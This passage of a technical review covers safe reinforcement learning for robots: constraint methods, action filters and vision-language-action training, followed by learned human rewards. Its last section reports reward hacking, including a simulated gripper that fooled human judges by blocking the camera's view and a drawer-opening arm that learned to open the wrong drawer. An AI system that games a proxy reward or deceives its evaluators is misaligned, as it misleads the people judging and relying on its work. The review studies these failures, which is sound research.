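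The G1 learned in simulation, with random pushes and errors in friction, joint readings and centre of mass. It chose joint targets fifty times a second. For squatting and crawling, it imitated recorded human movements. The fourth task used a Crazyflie, a small drone, which had to fly to a hovering point that changed every five seconds while some obstacles drifted at random and others came straight at it.

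| Task | Safe set | Result against plain PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | Height, tilt and centre of pressure as above | Far fewer violations, similar final reward |
| Squatting | Base at least 0.4 m high | Kept to the height limit, which plain PPO broke |
| Crawling | Base and head at most 0.2 m high | Kept to the height limit, which plain PPO broke |
| Drone | At least 0.1 m from obstacles and the arena's edge | Few violations, similar task return |

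Mestres and colleagues plot the violation rates as curves averaged over five training runs, but don't state the numbers. They count episodes with at least one violation, so a brief stumble counts the same as ten seconds on the floor.

In the walking task, plain PPO's reward already provided some protection through fixed-weight terms for an upright body, a base height of about 0.79 metres and soft footfalls. The constraint reduced violations further. For the drone, the team also gave PPO penalties for collisions and near misses, but it still traded safety for a higher return, and larger penalties made training unstable. The team acknowledges that more careful tuning might have helped.

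The squatting task had the most thorough comparison. Mestres and colleagues' method beat CPO on both safety and task performance. It was also safer than PPO-Lagrangian, the multiplier method built on PPO, with very similar task performance. CPO used a trust region of 0.01 and collected a different number of steps per simulated robot, so it might have come closer with other settings.

Plain PPO with a penalty for leaving the safe set did about as well as the new method, provided that the penalty had the right weight. The constraint therefore did not lead to a better squat than a weighted sum could produce, but it avoided the search for the weight. Mestres and colleagues found that the right weight depended heavily on the task and saw no clear way to choose it in advance. The ant's weights of 1 and 5 and the search for weights in *ContactRL* show the same difficulty.

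The new method also has settings, which the team says needed little tuning for the drone. But the team used a = 0.1 for the drone and a = 0.00002 for the humanoid, a 5,000-fold difference. In theory, a poor choice of a is still less harmful than a poor choice of w, because a governs how quickly the policy may approach its limit, while w determines where the policy ends up.

Policies for the G1 and the Crazyflie ran on the real machines without further training, and the drone avoided obstacles while staying inside its arena. The team does not report violation rates for the hardware, so these tests show that the policies work outside simulation but not how often they break their limits there. The crawling limit does little to protect the robot unless there is something low overhead, so walking is the clearest test of robot safety among the humanoid's tasks.

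### What the guarantee requires

The proof that safe policies stay safe assumed exact gradients. A real algorithm has to estimate both the cost and its gradient from rollouts, so Mestres and colleagues work out how many it needs. Let each sampled cost lie between −B and B. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the chance that the average of N samples misses its expected value by more than e is at most 2 exp(−Ne²/2B²). The team allows a failure chance of p per update and gives half of it to the cost estimate, which requires

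N ≥ 2B² ln(4/p) / e²

The gradient has one component for each of the network's n parameters. To keep the length of its total error below e, every component has to be accurate to within e/√n, and each can fail separately. If G bounds the size of each sampled component, this requires

N ≥ 2nG² ln(4n/p) / e²

With B = G = 1, an error of 0.05, a failure chance of 0.001 and 100,000 parameters, each update needs about 6,600 rollouts to estimate the cost and about 1.6 billion to estimate the gradient. This network size is realistic, since the connections between hidden layers alone number about 41,000 in the walking policy and 164,000 in the squatting policy. At ten seconds each, 1.6 billion rollouts amount to about 500 years of walking, while the entire training run for the walking policy contained about four months of it.

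Each walking update used 2,048 fragments of 0.64 seconds. The algorithm stops adding up cost at the end of a fragment, so if a misplaced foot causes a fall one second later, the fall adds nothing to the estimated cost of that footstep. Longer fragments would reduce this error, but more fragments of the same length would not.

Failure chances also add up across updates. After 1,000 updates at 0.001 each, the guarantee holds with a probability of at least 1 − 1,000 × 0.001 = 0, so it guarantees nothing, and the walking policy took about 8,000 updates. This is easy to fix because p appears only inside a logarithm. Keeping the total failure chance to 1 per cent over 8,000 updates would take about 2.1 billion rollouts per update instead of 1.6 billion. The number of parameters and the permitted error are much harder to compensate for. The worst-case bound on the gradient also matters. If every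 sampled component stayed within 0.01 instead of 1, the requirement would fall to about 158,000 rollouts per update.

Even with enough rollouts, the guarantee tolerates some excess cost. Without systematic errors in the estimates, the tolerance is at least

e + e² / (2ab)

With the humanoid's a = 0.00002 and b = 1, an error of 0.05 gives a tolerance of more than 62. A robot that spent its whole episode outside the safe set would have a discounted cost of about 99, so a policy could be unsafe most of the time and still fall within the theorem's tolerance. With the drone's a = 0.1, the same formula gives a tolerance of only about 0.06. Mestres and colleagues suggest tightening the limit by the tolerance for anyone who needs exact compliance, but this would not work for the humanoid. Even a policy that never leaves the safe set has a cost at most 0.02 below the limit, so no policy could meet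 a limit tightened by 62, or even by the drone's 0.06.

The predicted recovery from an unsafe start is slow for the same reason. With a step size of 0.5, the humanoid's excess cost needs to shrink by only one part in 100,000 per update, or about 8 per cent over the whole walking run. The theorem doesn't explain why violations were rare in training.

Mestres and colleagues acknowledge much of this gap. They state that the experiments don't meet the theorem's conditions on the number of rollouts and the step size, and that the guarantees are loose compared with the safety they observed. PPO's repeated small updates, the learned estimates of future reward and cost, and a common shortcut in how the algorithm applies the discount all introduce systematic errors, for which the team has no tight bounds. The crawling task tightened its height limit from 0.3 to 0.2 metres during training, but the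 proof assumes a fixed limit. The team names better estimators and weaker assumptions as future work. Until those exist, the evidence that the G1 walks safely comes from the measured violation rates, as it would for a policy trained with a fixed weight.

### Checking each footstep

A safety constraint used only in training cannot block a bad action once the robot is at work. Paredes and Hereid (2026), in *Model-Informed Safe Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion via Step-to-Step Prediction*, therefore combine a safety penalty in training with a filter that checks each planned footstep. Their robot is a simulated Digit, a two-legged humanoid. The filter models the robot as an inverted pendulum, a weight balanced on a leg, and predicts the pendulum's state when the foot next lands.

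One danger is that a sideways push carries the body over the standing foot, which forces the legs to cross and collide. In the model this depends on an energy per kilogram:

E = v²/2 − g u² / (2H)

Here v is the sideways speed at landing, u is the sideways distance from the body to the new foot, H is the body's height and g is the acceleration of gravity. If E is negative, the body swings back before it passes over the foot. Paredes and Hereid keep E between −0.464 and −0.012. For a pendulum one metre tall moving sideways at 0.5 metres a second, the foot must land between 17 and 35 centimetres out. At 0.8 metres a second, the range is 26 to 40 centimetres. If the policy chooses a spot outside this range, the filter moves it to the nearest permitted one.

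The team proves that this check keeps the pendulum within its safe set, but the pendulum lacks Digit's arms, heavy legs and imperfect motors. For the full robot, the team relies on experiments, as Mestres and colleagues do. In a simulated trial with repeated pushes, the robot broke its safety conditions less often than one trained without the penalty or filter, but its sideways speed varied more. Its wider steps kept its legs apart but also made it worse at holding the speed its operator requested.

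## Robots that follow language instructions: cost limits and learned safe regions

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction in words, such as "find a bed", into robot actions. Engineers usually train one to imitate recorded demonstrations, and some then improve it with reinforcement learning. The human return J_H measures success at the instructed task. The cost J_C is broader than in the earlier cases because it covers damage to surrounding objects as well as to the robot.

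### A cost limit in simulated homes

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, put a cost limit on a model that had already learned household tasks by imitation. Their simulated robot has wheels and an arm. In computer-generated homes, it has to find an object, pick one up, or do both, within 600 steps. They defined five kinds of violation. The table gives the average cost per episode for each kind, compared with FLaRe, an earlier method that rewards only task success:

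| Category | Violation | FLaRe | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | Colliding in a cramped space | 7.79 | 0.54 |
| Blind spot | Hitting something the robot saw earlier but no longer sees | 3.73 | 1.09 |
| Fragile collection | Disturbing the objects around the one it is handling | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Critical point | Knocking down something precarious, such as a knife on a table edge | 0.22 | 0.06 |
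| Dangerous equipment | Touching a hazard, such as a hot stove | 0.02 | 0.07 |

To find the precarious objects, the simulator gives every object a tiny push and notes which ones move. None of the categories concerns people.

Each violation costs 1, and a single multiplier, which rises and falls as in the humanoid's constrained training, keeps the total within a limit. The team set the limit at a fifth of FLaRe's cost. The results on the three tasks were:

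| Task | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA | Cost, FLaRe | Cost, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Pick one up | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.4 | 8.1 |

Total cost across the three tasks fell by 84 per cent, while success rose by an average of 3 percentage points. The paper also gives the cost on the last task as 9.0 in another table. The limit for that task, a fifth of FLaRe's cost, is about 8.7, so it is unclear whether the policy met it.

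Zhang and colleagues report that no fixed penalty that met the limit reached the same success rate. The training scenes also mattered, because a multiplier can only discourage violations that happen during training. When they trained with the same algorithm in simple one-room scenes without the designed hazards, the safety cost on the object-finding task rose from 1.9 to 5.0 and success fell to 64.5 per cent.

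The trained policy also had a low cost on tasks that every method failed. It averaged 2.2, compared with 71.7 for FLaRe, which kept colliding with things while making no progress.

The method's weakness is that it adds up unlike events. Bumping into a wall adds as much to the cost as touching a hot stove, so the multiplier mostly responds to collisions in corners and blind spots, which made up 96 per cent of FLaRe's cost. Contact with dangerous equipment was about three times as frequent as under FLaRe, although Zhang and colleagues describe an improvement in all five categories. The counts are small, perhaps 13 violations against 4 in 200 episodes, so the difference may be due to chance. If the increase was real, a limit on the total would not have prevented it, but a separate limit for each category would have. So would a higher cost for stoves, which the team names as future work.

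### The worst moment instead of the total

Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, replace the total with the worst moment of the episode. They begin with a safety margin ℓ(s), which is positive in a safe state and negative during a violation. It could be the distance to the nearest obstacle minus the clearance that the engineers require. Leaving out the discount, the safety value of a state is

V(s) = max over policies of ( min over all later times t of ℓ(s_t) ), starting from s

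The formula finds the smallest margin each policy would ever reach, then takes the largest of these. If V(s) is at least zero, some policy can keep the robot safe from then on, so s belongs to the safe set. The idea comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a part of control theory used to calculate which states a system can be kept out of.

Suppose a robot drives towards a table and its margins over three steps are 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1. Let the cost of a step be the size of the violation:

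| Step | Margin | Cost | Total cost from here on | Worst margin from here on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

Both measures give a warning at the first step, when the table is still far away. But if the last margin were 0.01, the total cost would be zero, the same as for a robot that never went near the table, while the worst margin of 0.01 would show how close the robot came. If the robot instead stayed against the table for ten steps at −0.1, the total cost would rise to 1.0 but the worst margin would still be −0.1. The worst margin therefore measures only the worst moment, while the total cost also reflects how long the margin stays negative.

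The two also lead to different rules. A limit of 0.1 on the expected total would allow this drive every time, because its total is exactly 0.1. It would also allow a crash with a margin of −1 in one episode out of ten. A rule that the worst margin must not be negative would forbid both.

The worst margins in the table are for one particular drive. If the robot could brake at step 2 and keep a margin of 0.15 from then on, the first two states would have a value of 0.15, because V is defined by the best available policy. Only the action of driving on would have a negative value. A safety critic therefore has to score actions as well as states.

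### An update that takes a minimum

As in Q-learning, an ordinary critic adds the present cost to the discounted estimate for the next step:

Q_C(s, a) = c(s) + γ Q_C(s′, a′)

The safety critic in *ShieldVLA* compares the two instead of adding them:

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) }

Here s′ is the next state, and with random outcomes the formula uses the average over next states. For the drive without braking and γ = 0.99, the calculation works backwards from the end:

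step 3: −0.1

step 2: 0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × (−0.1) = −0.097

step 1: 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × (−0.097) = −0.091

The discount has a mathematical purpose. Each round of updates shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size, so in a small problem with exact calculations the estimates converge to a single answer. But the discount also limits how far ahead the critic can warn. If the margin stays at 0.5 until a violation of −0.1 that is k steps away, the value is

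0.5 − 0.6 γ^k

With γ = 0.99, this is negative up to 18 steps ahead. With γ = 0.95, which Tayal and Nambi used for TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, it is negative only up to 3 steps, or 0.3 seconds, ahead. A negative value still means that trouble is unavoidable, but trouble may now be unavoidable even when the value is positive. Treating every value up to 0.1 as unsafe, as they did when training TurtleBot, extends the warning in this example to 7 steps.

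### Reward or recovery, but not both

The critic controls which signal trains the policy. In each state, it scores the action that the policy currently favours. If the score is above a threshold δ, only the task reward changes the policy. If it is at or below δ, the reward has no effect, and training pushes the policy towards actions with higher safety scores:

loss = z × (task loss) − β (1 − z) × Q, where z = 1 if Q > δ and z = 0 otherwise

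In the drive towards the table, all three values are negative, so all three steps train recovery, including the first, where the margin is 0.5.

The gate is an extreme version of the changing weight that Huang and colleagues used for their balancing robot. It gives safety either full weight or none, based on a forecast instead of the robot's current tilt, so it can in principle account for whether the robot is already recovering.

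ShieldVLA uses a multiplier, β, tied to a limit on the average cost per episode. Raising an ordinary multiplier changes what the policy learns everywhere, but β applies only in states that the critic has flagged, so raising it doesn't directly make the robot more cautious in open space.

In theory, the critic estimates whether any policy could stay safe, so its update needs the best next action. In the household tasks, the program can find that action by comparing all 20 possible actions. The other robots have continuous actions, so the update uses an action from the current policy instead, and the critic estimates whether that policy will stay safe. Early in training, when the policy is poor, the gate may therefore block the reward in states where a better policy could stay safe.

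### Safety margins from a rubric

Tayal and Nambi estimate a safety margin from camera images using a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images. For TurtleBot, the model rates each image from 0 to 1 on five questions: how close the nearest obstacle is, whether the robot is heading for it, whether they are touching, how much of it is hidden, and how much room there is to manoeuvre. A program multiplies each rating by a weight from 2 to 5 and adds the results.

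It then converts the sum to a margin using one label per episode, which records whether anything unsafe happened. Every image takes its episode's label, so if a robot collides in the last of 100 images, the first 99 also count as unsafe. This saves people from labelling each image but makes the boundary between safe and unsafe less precise.

For the household robot, the questions follow the five categories in *SafeVLA*, and dangerous equipment has a higher weight than corners. One question is whether the robot hit something it had seen earlier, which a single image cannot show. The published prompt also includes a statement that the simulator has detected a violation, even though the method needs scores for safe images too.

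The scores only weakly separate unsafe images from safe ones. One test measures how often a random unsafe image scores worse than a random safe one, so guessing gives 0.5. The result on difficult TurtleBot images was 0.51. It rose to 0.61 after a larger model generated two more questions from pairs of images that the scorer had misranked, including one about how far an obstacle overlaps the robot's footprint. The result for household navigation was 0.55, but that test used the episode labels, so even a perfect scorer would have fallen short of 1.

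A better scorer also made little difference to the trained robot. TurtleBot succeeded in 54 per cent of episodes at a cost of 6.9 with the larger scorer, and in 56 per cent at a cost of 7.6 with one a quarter of the size. Training may work with only approximate scores, but the critic's safe set is then approximate too.

### Five benchmarks

Tayal and Nambi ran their tests on five simulated tasks. They counted an episode as a success only if it contained no violation, so their success rates for SafeVLA are lower than those in the SafeVLA paper.

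| Task | Success, SafeVLA | Success, ShieldVLA | Cost, SafeVLA | Cost, ShieldVLA | Cost reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car seen from above | 22% | 32% | 2.66 | 1.30 | 51% |
| TurtleBot navigation | 34% | 54% | 14.6 | 6.90 | 53% |
| Household navigation | 59% | 68% | 1.82 | 1.44 | 21% |
| Household fetching | 34% | 49% | 8.98 | 5.50 | 39% |
| Robot arm reaching past a cylinder | 34% | 45% | 13.4 | 3.50 | 74% |

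The paper reports that cost fell by 57 per cent on average and success rose by 13 percentage points. The success figure matches the table, but the cost figure does not, since the five reductions average 47 per cent and the combined cost fell by 55 per cent.

The gains were smallest in household navigation, where the multiplier had already kept the cost low. ShieldVLA's cost there varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.23, so a difference of 0.38 from a single figure for SafeVLA is weak evidence of an improvement. The cost fell the most on the arm task but remained well above the budget of 2.0 that β was supposed to enforce.

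A test on TurtleBot separates the effect of the critic from that of the gate. It used the same critic and the same rubric, but turned low safety values into an ordinary penalty with a multiplier:

| Method | Success | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SafeVLA | 34% | 14.6 |
| Safety critic used as a penalty | 33% | 7.8 |
| Safety critic used as a gate | 54% | 6.9 |

Tayal and Nambi credit the gate for the overall improvement, but the table suggests that switching to the new critic accounts for nearly nine tenths of the fall in cost, while the gate accounts for all of the rise in success. This fits the argument for the gate, which is that a penalty applied everywhere makes a robot needlessly cautious. These figures cover only one task, though, and the split might differ on the other four.

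Another test replaced the rubric with a simple signal of +1 when safe and −5 on collision. On TurtleBot, success fell from 54 to 31 per cent and cost fell from 6.9 to 2.8. On the arm, success fell from 45 to 25 per cent and cost fell from 3.5 to 1.2. An owner who cared mainly about protecting the machine would therefore prefer the simple signal on both robots. In household fetching, it raised success from 49 to 60 per cent but also raised cost from 5.5 to 7.1. Household navigation was the only case where the rubric did better on both measures, and the difference was small.

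The results also depend on the threshold δ. For the simple car, raising δ from 0 to 0.05 cut the cost from 4.2 to 0.8 and raised success from 42 to 46 per cent. Both results at 0.05 are better than those in the main table, where the team set δ to 0.2.

After training, the policy runs alone, without the critic, the gate or the vision-language model. This keeps the robot fast, but nothing checks its actions. Tayal and Nambi tested the policy under unfamiliar colours and lighting. On TurtleBot, its cost rose by 55 per cent, the same proportion as for SafeVLA, while in household navigation it fell by nearly half. They attribute the robustness to the gate steering the robot into recovery sooner when images look unfamiliar. That can't be the reason, because the gate doesn't run after training. The policy may have learned to keep farther from obstacles.

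### Rehearsing collisions in a video model

To avoid real collisions, *SafeDojo* (2026) has the robot practice in a video world model, a network that generates the images a robot's camera would record if the robot carried out given actions. From the current image and eight proposed actions, the model generates the next eight images. Repeating this step simulates a whole attempt at a task.

One network estimates from each generated image whether the task has succeeded. Another estimates the probability of touching an obstacle at each of the eight steps, using the world model's internal summary of the scene and the proposed actions. The cost of an attempt is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, a compromise between adding them all up and taking only the highest. The policy makes 16 attempts from the same starting image, and training favours those with more success and less cost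 than the others, using a multiplier to weight the cost.

For each group of four tasks, the world model and the contact predictor learned from 1,500 simulated attempts, half of which included a collision. The team needed no unsafe data from a real robot. On held-out simulated data, the contact predictor scored between 0.91 and 0.97. ShieldVLA's rubric scored 0.55 and 0.61 on the same measure, but the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. Even so, labels for individual collisions are clearly useful where a simulator can supply them.

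The multiplier changes so slowly during training that its starting value acts much like a fixed weight, and someone has to search for a good one. In a test on one task, the policy succeeded without a collision in 58 per cent of episodes when the multiplier started at 0.2, but in only 38 per cent when it started at 0.1 and 26 per cent when it started at 0.6. With the cost at its final level of 0.1, half the limit, the multiplier falls by 0.005 per update. Moving from 0.6 to 0.2 would therefore take about 80 updates, and training lasted at most 100.

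### A filter on every action

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) leaves the policy unchanged and corrects its actions while the robot works. Its system, AEGIS, uses a vision-language model to identify, from the instruction, the one object most likely to get in the way. Another network finds that object in the image, and depth cameras measure its shape. AEGIS then encloses the object and the robot's gripper in separate ellipsoids, or stretched spheres.

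Let h be the gap between the two ellipsoids. Twenty times a second in simulation, the filter solves

minimise |u − u_policy|²

subject to: rate of change of h ≥ −10 h

where u is the action the robot will take and u_policy is the one its policy proposed. This is a control barrier function, a rule that limits how fast a system may approach danger. With a gap of 10 centimetres, the gripper may approach at up to 1 metre a second. At 2 centimetres the maximum is 20 centimetres a second, and at 1 millimetre it is 1 centimetre a second, so the gap shrinks but never reaches zero. If the gripper is 2 centimetres away, approaching at 50 centimetres a second and moving sideways at 30, the filter cuts the approach to 20 and leaves the sideways motion alone. If the proposed action already satisfies the rule, the filter does nothing. The calculation takes about a third of a millisecond.

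Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle if the system identifies the right object and the ellipsoids fully enclose the obstacle and the gripper. The camera processing can break these conditions. To remove stray measurements, the program discards the 20% of points farthest from the object's centre, which may include its real edges. The proof also doesn't cover the rest of the arm or any second obstacle.

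The paper introduces a benchmark, SafeLIBERO, that adds obstacles to 16 existing tabletop tasks. With the filter, the share of episodes without a collision rose from 17 to 69 per cent, and task success rose from 58 to 68 per cent. Success improved because the unfiltered arm often knocked over obstacles, which then blocked its target. On long tasks, though, success fell from 54 to 46 per cent. The filter can push the arm into positions that were rare in the policy's training data, such as high above the table, and the policy may then fail to bring the arm back.

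### Training against filtering

*SafeDojo* compares both kinds of protection on the same base policy. The table covers the SafeLIBERO episodes in which the obstacle is close to the target, averaged over all 16 tasks:

| Method | Episodes without collision | Task success | Success without collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 63.9% | 52.1% | 39.0% |
| Base policy with the filter from Hu and colleagues | 81.5% | 32.4% | 28.5% |
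| Training method from Zhang and colleagues | 71.3% | 54.3% | 45.0% |
| *SafeDojo* | 72.8% | 64.5% | 53.3% |

The filter prevented the most collisions but made the robot much less successful at its tasks. The comparison may overstate this loss because the time limits apparently differed on the long tasks. Failed episodes with the filter ended at 500 steps there, while episodes under other methods ran longer. Even with the long tasks excluded, the filter reduced success from 55 to 39 per cent.

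Hu and colleagues saw success rise instead, probably because their base policy collided more often. It avoided collisions in only 17 per cent of episodes, so the filter prevented many collisions that would have ruined the task. The base policy in *SafeDojo* had learned from collision-free demonstrations and already avoided collisions in 64 per cent of episodes. The filter had fewer collisions to prevent there, but it could still push the arm into positions unfamiliar to the policy.

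On a real arm, with ten trials of each of five tasks, *SafeDojo* succeeded without a collision in 35 of 50 trials. The method from Zhang and colleagues did so in 18 and the filter in 8. In simulation, with obstacles in positions absent from training, *SafeDojo* and the method from Zhang and colleagues were practically equal, at 49.6 and 49.5 per cent.

In training, a robot can learn a route around an obstacle, while this filter only limits its next movement. Training can also cover hazards that are hard to describe as a distance, such as a knife balanced on a table edge. But even the policy from *SafeDojo* touched an obstacle in more than a quarter of the episodes in the table. A filter works with policies not trained for safety, and its rule is easy to inspect, but it protects only against hazards it can recognise from camera images.

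Training alone seems reasonable when the risk is scratches and spilled cups, because a filter that ruins half the tasks does more harm than it prevents. Where one impact could wreck the gripper, the robot also needs a filter, and its policy should train with the filter on so that it becomes familiar with the corrected positions. Hu and colleagues recommend training data from such positions. Paredes and Hereid's walking robot already combines a safety penalty in training with a check on each footstep. The critic from *ShieldVLA* could also serve as a filter, since it can score any proposed action, but it would then block or allow actions based on the rubric's rough scores.

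## Learned human rewards and how a policy games them

The simulated household robots learned from a program that checked whether they had found the right object. A real home provides no such signal, and it is hard to write a formula for whether a table has been wiped well. Engineers can instead train a network to predict which behaviour people would approve of, and use its output as the reward r_H. That output is a proxy reward, meaning a stand-in for what people want. The safety margins that ShieldVLA took from a vision-language model are also proxies.

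Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed in 2017 that deep networks could learn a reward from human judgements. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 judgements, which took less than an hour of a person's time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward by hand, but it produced a less elegant flip. Another simulated robot, which was supposed to grasp objects, learned to fool the human judges by holding its gripper between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping. The researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges see depth. Policies still exploit learned rewards in similar ways.

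### From comparisons to a reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, describe the method behind the backflip. A person watches two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls them equal or skips the pair. A network assigns a reward to every step, and the sum over a clip is its score, R₁ or R₂. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, turns the two scores into a probability:

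P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the scores are 2 and 1, the model expects people to prefer clip 1 in 73 per cent of cases. To fit the network, the program minimises the sum of −ln P over the choices people made. In this example, choosing clip 1 adds 0.31 to the sum and choosing clip 2 adds 1.31. People also make mistakes, and if the scores were 10 apart, a single mistake would add 10. The team therefore assumed that 10 per cent of answers are random, so no single answer can add more than about 3.

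The policy learns from the predicted reward by ordinary reinforcement learning. At the same time, a program asks people to compare clips of the policy's recent behaviour, and the reward network is refitted to all the comparisons so far. With 700 comparisons, this method nearly matched training on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks.

A reward learned this way is hard to weigh against damage, because the gap between two scores reflects how consistently people choose, not how much they care. If 99 people in 100 prefer a plate placed neatly to one placed slightly askew, the best-fitting gap is ln 99, or about 4.6. The gap is the same if 99 in 100 prefer an intact plate to a broken one. *A human-centered safe robot reinforcement learning framework with interactive behaviors* points out that a robot may have to balance people with different values. If they split evenly, the gap is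 zero, just as it would be if nobody had a preference. Engineers could read the box-carrying robot's weight on damage as a number of boxes, but a weight has no such plain meaning against a learned reward. A limit on J_C avoids the problem because it doesn't require converting damage into the learned reward's units.

### Asking for reasons, and separating the objectives

Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, add a learned reward to a hand-written one. Their simulated robot drives to a goal across a two-dimensional off-road map with obstacles, and at each step it receives

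r = r_task + λ r_human

The task reward pays for progress and penalizes collisions. The human reward comes from 350 comparisons between routes, in which people also ticked their reasons, such as safe clearance, a shorter path or smoothness. One network learned to predict both the choices and the reasons. The team also tried a smoothing term, which penalizes rewards that are large or that change quickly from step to step. Three people then compared routes without knowing which policy had produced them:

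| Human reward learned from | Success, λ = 0.1 | Success, λ = 0.2 | Preferred by judges, λ = 0.1 | Preferred by judges, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 66.7% | 65.0% | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% | 65.4% | 66.6% |
| Choices, with smoothing | 75.0% | 81.7% | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| Choices and reasons, with smoothing | 78.3% | 73.3% | 67.2% | 80.0% |

The task reward alone gave a success rate of 67.5 per cent, so a human reward learned only from choices didn't help. The judges also liked the routes less when this human reward had more weight, although it is meant to produce routes that people prefer. With three judges, the drop from 33 to 23 per cent could be chance, and the paper doesn't make clear which policy each route was competing against. Adding people's reasons for their choices helped a good deal, but smoothing alone did at least as well and needed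 no extra input from people. The paper also gives a success rate of 77.5 per cent for the combined reward at λ = 0.2, which matches none of these rows.

The human reward in this system partly protects the robot. At λ = 0.2, reasons and smoothing together raised average clearance from 1.78 to 2.18, because the judges liked routes that stayed away from obstacles.

*MAPL* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human judges with a language model, GPT-5-mini. The model reads a four-legged robot's states, sampled at regular intervals, and ranks pairs of runs separately on how closely the robot follows the commanded speed, how stable its body is and how smoothly it moves. A network learns a score for each. The team then adds the scores with hand-set weights of 1.5 for speed, 1.0 for stability and 0.1 or 0.25 for smoothness, depending on the terrain. The reward for a step is the change in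 this total since the previous step. Comparisons between equally long clips can't determine a constant added to all the scores, but subtracting the previous total cancels it.

The language model's rankings agreed more often with an expert's hand-written reward when it was asked about speed, stability and smoothness separately. Chen and colleagues checked its rankings of 100 pairs against the reward. Its overall rankings agreed 63 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Its separate rankings agreed 88 per cent of the time for speed, 76 for stability and 98 for smoothness. In simulation, a Unitree Go2 trained on these separate rankings followed speed commands about as well as one trained on the expert's reward, or better.

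Stability is the closest of the three to the robot-safety cost, and the language model got about one pair in four wrong. The expert's reward also penalized high torques, exceeded joint limits and blows to the thighs and calves, none of which appear in the three prompts. An engineer who wants to protect the robot would do better to measure these quantities directly and use the language model only for what people want.

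### When a proxy can be gamed

Reward hacking means scoring high on a proxy reward while doing badly on what it stands for. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a precise test of whether a proxy leaves room for it. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

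Switching from π to π′ then looks like an improvement but makes things worse.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner values those two rooms more, so the proxy and true rewards form a hackable pair. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, the two rewards never rank two fixed choices of rooms in opposite orders. This pair is still hackable if the robot's policy can use chance. A robot that flips a coin to decide whether to clean the attic, and does nothing else, averages 0.5 on both rewards, while a robot that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward.

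Skalse and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. Among all stochastic policies, the only proxies that can't be hacked are those that rank every policy as the true reward does, apart from the useless case in which one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. Suppose that the proxy and the true reward agree on the best and the worst policy, and scale both so that these score 1 and 0. If some other policy scores 0.9 on the proxy and 0.7 on the true reward, compare it with a weighted coin that picks the best policy 80 per cent of the time and the worst otherwise. The coin scores 0.8 on both, so the proxy ranks it below the other policy and the true reward ranks it above. Only a proxy that matches the true score for every policy avoids such reversals.

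By this standard, almost every learned reward is hackable, including those that work well. The test counts any pair of policies that the learned and true rewards rank in opposite orders, even a pair that training would never come across, and Skalse and colleagues call it arguably too strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a useful definition needs a threshold on the true reward. The resulting definition, stated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true return than the reference policy.

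### Opening the wrong drawer

The two definitions can disagree about a real robot. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a network that looks at eight frames of a run and estimates the probability of success. The team trained in simulation, where a program could check which drawer had really opened, and then ran the policies on a physical arm, with 120 trials for each row:

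| Policy | Opened the middle drawer | Opened the wrong drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the true outcome | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Success rose under Robometer, but the arm also opened the wrong drawer almost three times as often, which someone tracking only the success rate would have missed. The 14-point gap from the policy trained on the true outcome has a 95 per cent interval of about 4 to 25 points. Simulation showed a 9-point gap with less uncertainty.

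Training raised the policy's success rate by 6.7 points, but it also raised how often the robot opened the wrong drawer by 15.9 points. If only successes count, the policy improved, and there is no sign of hacking under the threshold definition. But if opening the wrong drawer does more than 0.42 times as much harm as a success does good, the robot was more useful before training. The harm would probably exceed that level if the drawer were full of medicines.

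Robometer also passes the usual accuracy test. It scores a random success above a random failure 85 per cent of the time, because most failures barely move anything and get low scores. When the failure involves the wrong drawer, the success scores higher only 54 per cent of the time, hardly better than guessing.

### Why more optimisation makes it worse

Suppose training maximises the proxy score, minus a penalty for moving away from the original policy. The best policy then has a simple form:

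new probability of a run ∝ old probability × exp(k × score)

The number k is small when the penalty is strong and grows as the penalty weakens. Luo and colleagues show that, for small k, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average score is above the average of the runs it competes with. In the drawer task, those are all the other runs. Runs with the wrong drawer can therefore become more common even if they score lower than successes, as long as they outscore the many runs in which little happens.

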